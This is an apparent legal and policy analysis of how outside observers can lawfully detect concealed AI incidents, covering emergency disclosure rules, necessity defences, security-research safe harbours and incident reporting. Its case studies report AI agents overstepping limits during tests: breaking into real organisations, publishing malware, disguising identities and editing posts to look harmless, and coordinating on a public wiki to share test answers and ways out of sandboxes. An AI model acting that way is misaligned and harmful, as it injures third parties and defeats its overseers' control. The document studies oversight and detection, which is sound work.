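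Organizations outside government can run CSIRTs. CZ.NIC, an association that also manages the Czech Republic's internet domain, has long run the country's national team under an agreement with the state. This is a partial exception to the rule that only data holders and governments have special powers, because CZ.NIC is neither a ministry nor the owner of the networks it scans. But it has this role only because the state appointed it, and a university or volunteer group could not take on the role without such an appointment.

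### Requests to other countries

An AI agent can easily attack a hospital in one country from a server in another, and the normal process for getting evidence from abroad can take months. The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which countries began signing in May 2022, would speed this up. It defines an emergency as a "significant and imminent risk to the life or safety of any natural person". In an emergency, a country's existing 24-hour contact point could ask another country's to get stored data quickly from a provider, without first making a formal request for legal assistance.

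The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect and did not have them by mid-2025. Even once it is in force, only authorities will be able to use its emergency procedures. Those procedures would suit the hospital attack well, but they would suit the case of the copied agents only if investigators could show an imminent risk to somebody.

Under the EU electronic-evidence rules that took effect in August 2026, a provider normally has ten days to answer another member state's order for data, but only eight hours in an emergency. Emergencies include an imminent threat to critical infrastructure if its disruption would endanger people. American providers have less freedom to help foreign police directly. Section 2702 lets them disclose messages under orders from countries that have a special agreement with the United States, but its emergency exception covers only disclosures to American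 government bodies.

### Can an outsider plead necessity?

Necessity is a defence for someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. American courts usually require four things:

1. The accused chose the lesser of two evils.
2. The harm was imminent.
3. The accused could reasonably expect the illegal act to prevent it.
4. There was no legal alternative.

English courts have mostly confined emergency-related defences to threats of death or serious injury. Section 34 of the German criminal code protects more interests, including property, but requires a present danger that the accused could not otherwise avert. The interest protected must also substantially outweigh the one harmed.

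The lack of a legal alternative is usually the hardest element for a self-appointed investigator to show. Someone who learns that AI agents are attacking a hospital can call the hospital or the police. Before excusing a wiretap, a court would want to know why that was not enough. The investigator might have a convincing answer if the police had ignored repeated warnings or if officials were hiding the attack.

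Investigators also have trouble showing that the illegal act would prevent the harm. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters had disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador. The Ninth Circuit rejected their necessity defence, partly because the protest could not stop the harm unless the government changed its policy. Someone who intercepts a company's messages to expose a danger similarly depends on others to act on the evidence. The defence is stronger if the investigator traces the machine attacking the hospital and the hospital can block it immediately.

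In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the US Supreme Court doubted whether federal courts can recognise a necessity defence that Congress has not provided. It also said the defence fails if Congress has already weighed the competing interests. Prosecutors could argue that Congress did so for emergency wiretaps when it restricted them to specially designated officers.

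David Shayler, a former officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave a newspaper secret documents in 1997 and later said this was necessary to protect the public from the agency's failings. In 2001 the Court of Appeal accepted that a related defence could in principle apply to charges under the Official Secrets Act, but he could not use it because he had not identified a specific, imminent threat that the disclosure would avert. A jury convicted him in 2002, and the judge imposed a six-month sentence. A person who exposes a general risk from a company's AI systems would have much the same problem.

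The German pig-farm case is the best counterexample. In 2013 three animal-rights activists entered a farm in Saxony-Anhalt at night and filmed conditions that broke animal-welfare rules. They had specific information about the farm, and they expected from earlier experience that officials would not act on a complaint without pictures. The Higher Regional Court in Naumburg upheld their acquittal in February 2018, accepting that necessity justified the trespass. That same year, an appeal court in Stuttgart rejected the necessity defence for activists who had entered a turkey farm.

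An outsider could make a similar argument if officials persistently ignored good evidence of a dangerous AI incident. But the activists filmed animals in a barn, whereas someone tapping a network would also record the private messages of people who had done nothing wrong, so it would be much harder to show that the interest protected substantially outweighs the harm. The activists also had to wait more than four years for a final acquittal. Necessity might save an investigator from punishment afterwards, but it doesn't require a company or provider to give the investigator access.

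Prosecutors can also decide not to charge someone who has no good defence. In 2008 a Sky News journalist secretly read the emails of John Darwin, a British man who had faked his own death in a canoe, and Sky passed evidence to the police. The Computer Misuse Act contains no public-interest defence, but in 2013 prosecutors decided that charging the journalist would not be in the public interest. An unknown volunteer investigating a powerful AI company might not be treated as leniently.

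### The three situations compared

The likely results are:

| Rule | Who may act | Hospital attack | Copied agents | Mere suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency disclosure | Provider, to the government | Yes | Only if it sincerely sees an urgent danger to life | No |
| US emergency wiretap | Designated officer | Yes, if there are grounds to suspect a person | Doubtful | No |
| US emergency pen register | Designated officer | Yes, if a crime is suspected | Possibly, for national security | No |
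| US trespasser rule | Official investigator, with the owner's permission | Probably, if a person is behind the agents | Doubtful on rented servers | No |
| US 2015 Act | Private body, on its own or a consenting owner's system | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only on those systems |
| GDPR vital interests | Anyone who holds the data | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| NIS2 scanning | National response team | Yes, to find weaknesses | Yes, to find weaknesses at covered cloud companies | Yes, if the company is covered |
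| UK emergency ground | Private body that holds the data | Yes, if serious enough | Doubtful | No |
| Budapest protocol | Authorities, once it is in force | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Necessity | Anyone, as a defence in court | Possible if legal help fails | Unlikely | No |

The exceptions work best for the hospital attack, which is also the hardest of the three to conceal. The hospital knows its network is down, has good reason to ask for help, and can let outsiders examine its systems. Its own logs may be more useful than anything an investigator could get from a provider.

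Emergency exceptions are much harder to apply to the copied agents because most require a danger to somebody's life or health. Renting a server is not an attack on it, even if the customer is an AI agent. Stolen passwords or credit cards would give the police a crime to investigate, but an agent that spent its operator's money through a valid account might give them little to investigate. The best American trigger is probably the threat to national security in the pen-register law. An official would have to take the danger seriously, and the surveillance would reveal only metadata.

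Suspicion alone does not satisfy any of the true emergency exceptions. The outsider may need the company's records to show that people are in danger, but must already have evidence of that danger before an exception applies. Outsiders usually try to persuade someone with lawful access to look instead. A cloud company can check its own logs without an emergency, and a CSIRT can scan a covered company without giving a reason, but neither has to tell the outsider what it finds.

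## What could an independent observer lawfully do to detect a concealed AI incident?

An independent observer can lawfully record traffic that reaches its own machines, scan public addresses, read public web pages and ask other people to check their records. In 2026 a few researchers who did little more than read public web pages found AI agents whose activity OpenAI had not disclosed. Showing who runs such agents is much harder for outsiders, because the evidence is usually in the private records of the developer, a cloud company or a network operator.

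### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can attack computers. In one exercise in July 2026, it gave seven models simulated networks to break into, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI found that agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test in 10 of the 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, the first on 25 July. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through the anonymity network Tor, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities that day, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, and told the public on 4 August.

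People outside the institute had seen part of this. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of these incidents, recounts that a maintainer refused the code and another user warned publicly that it was malware. But the agent was using invented identities, so these people had no obvious way to connect it with a government institute. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. *For the General Counsel*, a comparison of the summer's incidents by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, points out that this made independent records more important. An outsider who sees something suspicious on a public page should therefore save a dated copy at once.

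Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, learned of an attack on its systems by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure between 11 and 13 July, during a test that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring of its own systems revealed the break-in. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing which model was behind it.

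OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert pointed OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff made the connection on 20 July through stolen login credentials in files the agents had left on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had also found the name of an OpenAI machine during its investigation. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. No outsider could have made this connection, because it depended on records that the two companies held privately.

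OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own tests. Starting on 23 July, it reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the two victims the company had reached had noticed nothing. One model had published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the package library's automatic defences removed it. The defences did not reveal that an AI model had made the package.

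Another of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets. If it had picked them at random from all of IPv4, a telescope of 500,000 addresses would have received about one probe on average. A telescope of 256 addresses would have had roughly one chance in 1,900 of receiving any. But the model was looking for working servers, so it may have avoided unused addresses altogether.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how four outside researchers uncovered a large incident by searching the public internet for traces of AI agents after the Hugging Face attack. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of website an agent could write on even if its owner had tried to limit it to reading, and its answers included old wikis. On DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site, they found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits,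 mostly in June, to exchange test answers and ways around their restrictions. A moderator had noticed some of the edits on 2 June and removed them as spam.

The researchers published their findings on 4 September. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it, and Reuters' sources said company officials had known for weeks. The European Commission said on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether regulators knew before the public did.

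Other people could then search for the same signs. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a German researcher who gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. The researcher's volunteer group says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, although much of that lacks independent confirmation. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the original four, told Fortune (2026) that the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period covered in their first report. The published pattern also led the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and has much better records than the volunteers, to check its own sites. In October it announced that it had found edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents.

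Journalists exposed two more cases. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* relied on people familiar with the matter, and Meta confirmed the story in August. Google learned in July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said it hadn't considered the break-ins serious enough to announce because they had caused no harm.

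| Incident | First to notice | Signal | From start to public disclosure | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | AISI's security staff | Data leaving through Tor | 10 days | Malicious code and false identities on GitHub |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Suspicious activity in its own systems | 8 days for the attack, 13 for the culprit | Scattered files on public services |
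| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | A review of old test records | Three to four months for the earliest | A package online for an hour, and some scanning |
| OpenAI's agents on wikis | A moderator, who treated it as spam | Unwanted edits | Nearly four months | The agents' own messages |

None of these accounts credits a network telescope or an internet-wide scan with the discovery. The evidence came from the attackers' records, the victims' records, inside sources and public web pages. Often the company had the evidence and wasn't looking at it. Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. An outsider therefore can't assume that a developer's silence is a cover-up. For about a week in July, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done.

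### Three observers and a silent developer

Suppose a developer's agents escape during a test and rent 40 cloud servers in several countries. From there they probe about two million random addresses a day for a particular software flaw and break into the servers that have it. After a week the developer discovers this and tells its government. Neither says anything in public, and the attacks continue.

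Three outsiders might notice the incident. A German public university runs a network telescope of 65,536 addresses, a British company scans the whole internet every day and sells the results, and a large American network operator carries some of the agents' traffic.

The university's telescope receives about 30 of the agents' packets a day. The university may record them because the agents sent them to its addresses, and it can probably keep them for several years if it needs them for research. Its researchers notice that the packets have an unusual pattern and come from the same 40 addresses, which a public register lists as belonging to cloud companies. They may connect to the 40 servers and read the banners. They can also set part of the telescope to reply, making that part a simple honeypot, and record whatever the agents type into it.

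The researchers still don't know who rented the servers. The cloud companies know, but the university can't compel them to tell it. The researchers might find out by guessing a password to get into one of the servers, but German criminal law prohibits this. They may still send the 40 addresses to the cloud companies' abuse teams and to the national response team.

Observers can publicly describe the pattern, the dates and the cloud companies involved, but it would be safer to leave out the IP addresses. Some may have passed to new customers, and a public list of attackers comes close to the data about criminal offences that European law mostly reserves for official bodies.

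The British scanning company can see the victims. On day 9, its scan finds 300 servers running the same unfamiliar service, which none of them ran on day 0. It can use its older scans to date each break-in to within about a day, which neither of the other observers can do. It can probably record the service's banner and keep it for as long as it has a good reason to.

One of the servers also has an open web page where the agents leave notes for one another. Fetching it is legally riskier than fetching an ordinary public page, because the server's owner doesn't know the page exists and the company has good reason to suspect this. Sending the unfamiliar service a command to see what it does would be more clearly a crime. Computer-misuse law therefore prevents the company from taking the steps that might show what the agents are doing.

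The company can avoid this problem by asking the server's owner for permission. An owner who has just learned of a break-in has good reason to agree, and may also have logs that no scan could provide. With consent from even a few of the 300 victims, the company could lawfully learn more than it would from scanning the rest for a year.

The company's remaining difficulties are mostly commercial. The developer may be a customer or may have opted out of the scans. The company can sell or publish totals, but its contracts may limit what else it can release. It shouldn't publish the 300 addresses while the servers are still vulnerable.

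The American operator has the best evidence. Its flow records show that 15 of the 40 servers have long-running encrypted connections to addresses registered to the developer. The law allows the operator to make these records to run and protect its network, but recording the encrypted traffic itself for someone else's investigation would be legally risky.

The operator could probably send its flow records to the German university, even though the university is public. The American limits on giving records to a "governmental entity" cover federal, state and local agencies, and on a plain reading they don't cover a foreign university. The operator could also share the 40 addresses with the American government as threat indicators, but this would achieve little if that government is concealing the incident.

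No rule requires the operator to share anything, and its contracts or privacy promises may forbid it to. Its lawyers may see no advantage in accusing a large company on behalf of strangers. The longer they hesitate, the more early flow records the operator will have deleted.

An operator in Germany would have a stronger reason to refuse. Under section 206 of the criminal code, telecoms employees who pass on protected information about customers' communications without authority face up to five years in prison. This information includes who was in contact with whom, so an employee who helped the university could commit a more serious offence than its researchers would by guessing a password.

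| | German university | British scanning company | American operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May collect** | Packets sent to its own addresses, and banners | Banners and ordinary public pages | Flow records for running and protecting its network |
| **May keep** | Several years, if the research needs them | As long as it has a good reason | No general federal limit |
| **May share** | With response teams, cloud companies and other researchers, with safeguards | With victims, response teams and customers, subject to contract | With private researchers; with the government only under an exception |
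| **May publish** | Patterns, dates and totals | Totals and technical signs | Totals; customer records are risky |
| **Rule that stops it** | German computer-misuse law, at the cloud servers' login | British computer-misuse law, when it tries to use the unfamiliar service | Contract or privacy promises; wiretap law if it records content |

The three observers could learn much more by working together. The university could send its 40 addresses to the operator, which would check them against its own records and reply only that it had found a link to the developer. Even that link could have another explanation, because a criminal who had broken into the developer's network could leave the same records, as could the developer's own staff if they were trying to shut the agents down.

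### What legal immunity would not fix

If a new law protected the university from punishment for anything it did in good faith, its researchers could log in to the 40 servers. Similar protection for telecoms staff would let a German operator help them. The researchers could also tap a cable, but most of the traffic they recorded would be encrypted, and several other problems would remain.

Traffic seldom shows whether an AI agent, an ordinary program or a person produced it. Only about one in a million of the attacks on Reworr and Volkov's honeypots came from a possible agent. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other attacks would have raised about a thousand false alarms for each possible agent. Agents are surely more common now, but even if their share of attacks were a hundred times larger and the detector caught every one, about nine in ten alarms would still be false. Many of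 the real agents would also be doing what their owners intended.

Writing reveals more than packets do, as the wiki case shows, but it can also mislead, because anybody can create an account with "OpenAI" in its name. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The one better clue was that the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from people or organisations linked to known OpenAI web addresses. The researchers still acknowledged gaps in what they knew about the agents' actions, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

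Recognising a model by its writing style, as Pasquini and colleagues do, requires samples from that model. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased research prototype, so an outsider could not have collected samples from it. If anyone can download a model, identifying it reveals almost nothing about who is running it.

Investigators may also depend on tools from the companies they are investigating. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own machines. The analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events, and Hugging Face says AI let it do in hours what would usually take days. A volunteer without suitable hardware would have found the analysis harder.

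### The risks of publishing

**Defamation.** An observer who accuses the wrong company may have to pay damages. In England, a company can sue only if the publication caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. A defendant who relies on truth has to prove the accusation was true. A defendant can also argue that they reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, which is easier if they checked the evidence and asked the company for a response. American law protects publishers more. A company that counts as a public figure must show that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

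The safest approach is to publish the observation separately from the accusation. Hugging Face described the attack in detail on 16 July and said that it didn't know which model was responsible. That statement was accurate and named nobody. The observers in the scenario could report that 40 cloud servers were attacking others, and say separately how confident they were about who controlled them. This lowers the legal risk but makes the report easier for the developer to ignore.

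Naming the victims of an AI incident could expose them to further attacks. Anthropic's models broke in using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and the victims Anthropic reached had not noticed. If an outsider had found the break-ins first and named those organisations, criminals could have used the same weaknesses before anyone fixed them. Anthropic told the victims on 27 July and published three days later without naming them. It also withheld most of the transcripts to protect them.

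Naming a victim can also reveal things it wants kept private, such as a loss of customer data. Withholding the name doesn't always keep it secret, though. In October, Anthropic published another account of its agents' activity without naming the websites, but the New York Times learned from two sources that one belonged to the US State Department.

An outsider who publishes an agent's messages may spread instructions for getting around security controls. At AISI, later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. Researchers can instead describe such messages and show the originals privately to people who need to check them.

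Observers abroad could endanger people inside the country that is hiding the incident by asking them to help, for instance by running a measurement device at home or renting a local server. In China, for example, Article 111 of the criminal law normally punishes illegally providing state secrets or intelligence to anyone abroad with five to ten years in prison, and up to life in especially serious cases. Officials can certify that information is secret after the event. Since July 2023, China's counter-espionage law has also covered data relating to national security and interests, even if it isn't formally secret. A volunteer might therefore be arrested without having known that their measurements showed anything sensitive.

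Prosecutors have used traffic records in such cases. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao emailed a website in New York about official instructions to the press before the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Yahoo gave the authorities account information that linked the email to an IP address at his newspaper's office and to a time exact to the second. In 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

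Informed consent is a weak safeguard because the organiser can't predict how officials will interpret a measurement. Encryption hides what a device sends but not its regular contact with a foreign research group. Foreign observers can avoid recruiting anyone by scanning from outside the country or renting servers in their own names, as Kempen and colleagues did with Tencent. They will miss some evidence, and the hosting company will know who they are, but nobody there has to take the risk for them.

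### Is the law the main obstacle?

One view is that the law prevents outsiders from detecting concealed incidents. In the scenario, for example, the record exists and the German telecoms employee might be willing to share it, but criminal law forbids sharing it. Legal uncertainty also stops some research before it begins, so nobody can tell from a list of known incidents how many others the law has kept hidden.

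The 2026 cases mostly support the alternative view that access to data and the difficulty of identifying culprits matter more than legal limits. Hugging Face could lawfully examine its own servers but couldn't tell whose agents had attacked them. The two victims that Anthropic reached were also free to monitor their networks and noticed nothing. According to Axios, the volunteers following agents from site to site could read the posts but usually couldn't tell who was running the agents. Computer-misuse and wiretap laws didn't cause any of these difficulties.

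Even invited investigators can have limited access. OpenAI asked the non-profit research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Redwood Research says that the review focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and left out the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the investigators identified about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages. No outsider could have recovered nearly as much. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August, and METR (2026) says that the broader data greatly strengthened the report. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access and so have a reason to limit their scrutiny.

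The two views overlap because the law partly decides who has access, by forbidding the German operator to share and letting the American one refuse. But immunity for researchers would mainly help them learn more about an attack they had already noticed. They would still need records to connect the attack to the developer, and in most of the 2026 cases the developer itself or a victim held those records.

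These cases are a poor guide to concealment by a state that punishes disclosure. They all involve American companies or a British institute, in countries where employees who talk to reporters may damage their careers but seldom risk prison. The reports about Meta and about OpenAI's silence over the wikis both relied on such employees. Where talking to a reporter could mean ten years in prison, criminal law may well be the main obstacle, and outsiders may have to rely on whatever traces the agents leave on machines in other countries.

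## Should the law give independent observers more room?

Most proposals to relax these limits would protect people who look for security flaws, but few would protect someone looking for a concealed AI incident. Security researchers who find a flaw normally tell the owner at once and keep it private until it is fixed, whereas an investigator who suspects a cover-up needs to avoid warning the company, keep the evidence and eventually publish it. Legislators could add a defence to computer-misuse law, give approved researchers access to companies' data, or leave detection to public bodies and make companies report to them. The incidents of 2026 are a reason to prefer access to data, because the decisive evidence was usually in private records that no scan could reach.

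### Britain's promised defence

British campaigners have argued since 2020 that the Computer Misuse Act criminalises ordinary security work. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected amendments to protect the people who do it, saying they would create a loophole that criminals could exploit, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The government changed its position that December, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised researchers a statutory defence, a protection in criminal law that an accused person can rely on in court.

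Ministers soon indicated that the defence would be narrow. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told a committee of MPs that the government was developing a "limited defence" to the section 1 offence of unauthorised access (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). An MP asked that month whether the defence would cover threat intelligence, which involves studying attackers and the machines they use. Jarvis replied only that any change must not undermine action against cyber criminals (*Cybersecurity*, 2026). Tracing escaped AI agents is much more like threat intelligence than like looking for flaws, so a defence that excluded threat intelligence would be of little use to people tracing them.

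In May 2026 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, placed the reform in a new National Security Bill. A week later, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described the details, based on people whom officials had briefed. To qualify, researchers would have to:

- do nothing more than scan internet-facing systems
- stop as soon as they identified a flaw
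- carry out the tests themselves, without directing anyone else to do them
- be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council

Officials said about 300 people held that accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the industry. Most academics, volunteers and foreign researchers in Britain would get nothing.

Even those 300 people would gain little. Companies such as Censys and Shodan already scan continuously from outside Britain, and connecting to a machine and reading its banner is probably already lawful in Britain. The legal risk begins when researchers try to confirm that a flaw is real. The plan would not protect them at that step, although owners routinely ask for proof before they act.

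The plan would not let the British scanning company in the earlier scenario send a command to the unfamiliar service it had found on 300 compromised servers. It might not even cover the company's daily scan, because the plan requires an accredited person to do the testing and a program runs the scan. According to The Record, the proposals did not address AI tools that test systems on their own.

### Would a broad defence help criminals?

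The government fears that a wider defence would give criminals legal cover. An intruder and a researcher can leave identical entries in a server's log, so an intruder caught early could claim to be a researcher. If prosecutors had to disprove that claim, some guilty people would probably go free.

Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Germany has no statutory defence either and American researchers rely largely on the Justice Department's policy. Only Belgium has a law clearly close to what British campaigners want, and it has not had that law for long.

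A better reply is that Parliament can set the conditions for the defence. It could require the accused to prove the defence, and could protect only people who had reported their findings promptly, which few criminals would do. The CyberUp Campaign, the main group pressing for reform, has long proposed that courts consider the likely harm and benefit of the research, whether it was proportionate, and the researcher's intent and competence. Protection would then depend on what somebody did. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, told The Record that tying protection to professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

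British researchers currently have to rely on informal reassurance. When one told a senior police officer about accessing a criminal's network during an investigation, the officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would take the public interest into account. An insurer is unlikely to accept that as protection, and a volunteer investigating a powerful company would be unwise to rely on it.

The government has also missed its timetable. In May 2026 it expected to introduce the bill later that year, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*. By late November, Martin (2026) was reporting in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that the bill would come in 2027. The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal, so the final version may be broader than the May plan. Meanwhile, the 1990 Act applies unchanged.

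### Belgium and Portugal

CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp Launches Report Showing UK Lagging Behind Peer Nations* presents Portugal as an example for Britain. In December 2025, Portugal used its law implementing the NIS2 Directive to exempt some security research from punishment for illegal access and interception. Belgium has had a similar safe harbour for hacking and interception offences since February 2023. Neither country requires researchers to be citizens, hold an accreditation or get the system owner's consent.

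| | British plan, as reported | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who qualifies** | Accredited British nationals | Anyone who does not intend fraud or harm | Anyone who seeks no money beyond normal professional pay |
| **What they may do** | Scan, and stop at the first flaw | Whatever is necessary and proportionate to confirm a flaw | Whatever is strictly necessary to find a flaw, without disrupting the system |
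| **Whom they must tell** | Not reported | The organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, within 24 hours | The owner and the national cybersecurity centre, immediately |
| **Limits on publishing** | Not reported | The national centre must agree | Data from the research stays confidential, and the researcher deletes it within ten days of the fix |

Portugal also excludes methods such as stealing passwords, installing malware, tricking staff and flooding a system with traffic. In Belgium, researchers must submit a full report within 72 hours of the discovery and get written agreement before testing certain sensitive systems, such as those of the police and intelligence services.

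These conditions make sense for a security flaw, because the owner needs to know quickly and publishing too early could help criminals. But they would defeat an investigation into a cover-up. A researcher who examined an AI developer's server would have to tell the developer within a day, which would give it time to remove the evidence. In Portugal the researcher would later have to delete their own copy. In Belgium a body that answers to the prime minister would have to give permission before the researcher could publish the flaw, and the government might be part of the cover-up.

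Both laws also require the researcher to be looking for vulnerabilities. A page of notes that AI agents have left for one another is not a vulnerability, and neither is a log showing when they arrived. In February 2026 the British opposition proposed a change with the same limitation. Ministers would have had to review the case for protecting "ethical vulnerability research", defined as research whose findings went only to those responsible for the system's security, so a researcher who took a finding to a newspaper would not have qualified.

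The Belgian and Portuguese laws could still help a researcher who starts with the victims. If agents had broken into servers in Antwerp, a researcher could confirm the flaw they had used and tell the owners, who have no reason to hide the attack. Some owners would probably share their logs. Since victims often don't notice a break-in, this indirect approach could uncover incidents that nobody would otherwise report.

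A defence written for concealed incidents would need different conditions. It might require specific grounds for suspicion and a written record of the researcher's purpose, filed in advance with a body outside government. The researcher could read but not change anything, would have to warn victims promptly, and could wait until just before publication to contact the suspected developer. Such a defence would let the British company examine the unfamiliar service, but that still would not reveal who had rented the agents' servers.

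### Access for approved researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) gives researchers a right to internal data that companies would rather keep private. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must apply to a national regulator and show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed the project's funding and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, the company has to provide the data.

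This law also requires approved researchers to make their results public free of charge. That makes it a much better model for exposing something a company wants to hide than Belgian law, which restricts publication of a flaw.

The approval route has existed for only about a year. The Commission had to write detailed rules first, and these took effect on 29 October 2025, three years after the Act became law. The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send a request to the platform, so even a successful applicant can wait four months for data. By then, an internet provider that deletes its flow records after 30 days would no longer have those from the time of the application.

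A simpler part of Article 40 covers data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. Non-profit groups can use it too, without a regulator's approval. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made access so burdensome that researchers often got incomplete or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The fine gives platforms a reason to cooperate, but it came more than two years after the duty began to apply to X.

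Very little of this applies to AI incidents. A researcher could plausibly use Article 40 to study agents running fake accounts on a large social network, because the Act covers risks to elections and public security. The old German wiki where OpenAI's agents exchanged messages is far too small for Article 40 to cover. Cloud companies that rent out servers are generally outside the rule because they don't spread their customers' content to the public. If a chatbot's search function counted as a search engine, its developer would have to share data about that service, but probably not the logs of an internal test that went wrong.

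The law could extend the same idea to those records. A regulator could require the American network operator in the earlier scenario to answer a single approved question, such as whether any of the 40 addresses had exchanged large amounts of data with the developer's network in a given week. A preservation order could stop the operator from deleting the relevant records while the regulator considered the request.

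Applicants would still have to explain what data they need and why, which is hard when they don't yet know what happened. A government that is hiding an incident could also pressure the regulator. An appeal to a court or approval by a regulator in another country would help, although neither would work quickly. Even so, researchers would be much better off than METR and Redwood Research, which needed OpenAI's invitation.

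### Making companies report

A government can also investigate for itself. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators of essential services, data centres and some other technology companies report significant incidents. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), they would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The reports would go to a regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre. Technology companies would also have to notify any customers the incident had probably harmed.

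Those customer notices may be the most useful part for outsiders. A regulator can keep a report confidential indefinitely, but a company that has written to hundreds of customers will find it much harder to keep the news from journalists. But the duty has a gap, because a company can report only what it knows, and OpenAI took about a week to learn of the Hugging Face attack.

Although the bill did not start out as an AI law, the opposition MP Ben Spencer proposed in February 2026 that incident reports should identify new kinds of failure involving machine learning, even where somebody had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The government took up a similar idea after the summer's incidents. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how companies could identify and report near misses, and planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious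 harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) added that the government would look at protecting hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight.

Near misses are worth reporting because outsiders can find little evidence of them. If staff stop an agent before it leaves the company's network, no network telescope or public web page will contain any trace of it. Only the company can describe what happened, and it has little reason to do so unless the law requires it.

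A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes that further regulations and a consultation with industry will follow, so much of the detail is undecided. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the amendment as letting the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Smith objects that ministers introduced it too late for proper scrutiny, and says friction with regulators already delays the release of some models in Britain.

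The objection about scrutiny is fair, since MPs and peers had little time to examine a broad power. But an inspector with the power to demand a developer's logs could establish in days what outsiders could never learn by scanning. Developers in other countries might still refuse, and Britain's strongest threat would probably be to restrict their business in Britain, which would also hurt British customers.

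None of this will happen soon. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on 7 December. Martin reports that enforcement is not expected until 2028. The October budget did set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to deal with AI agents that act on their own.

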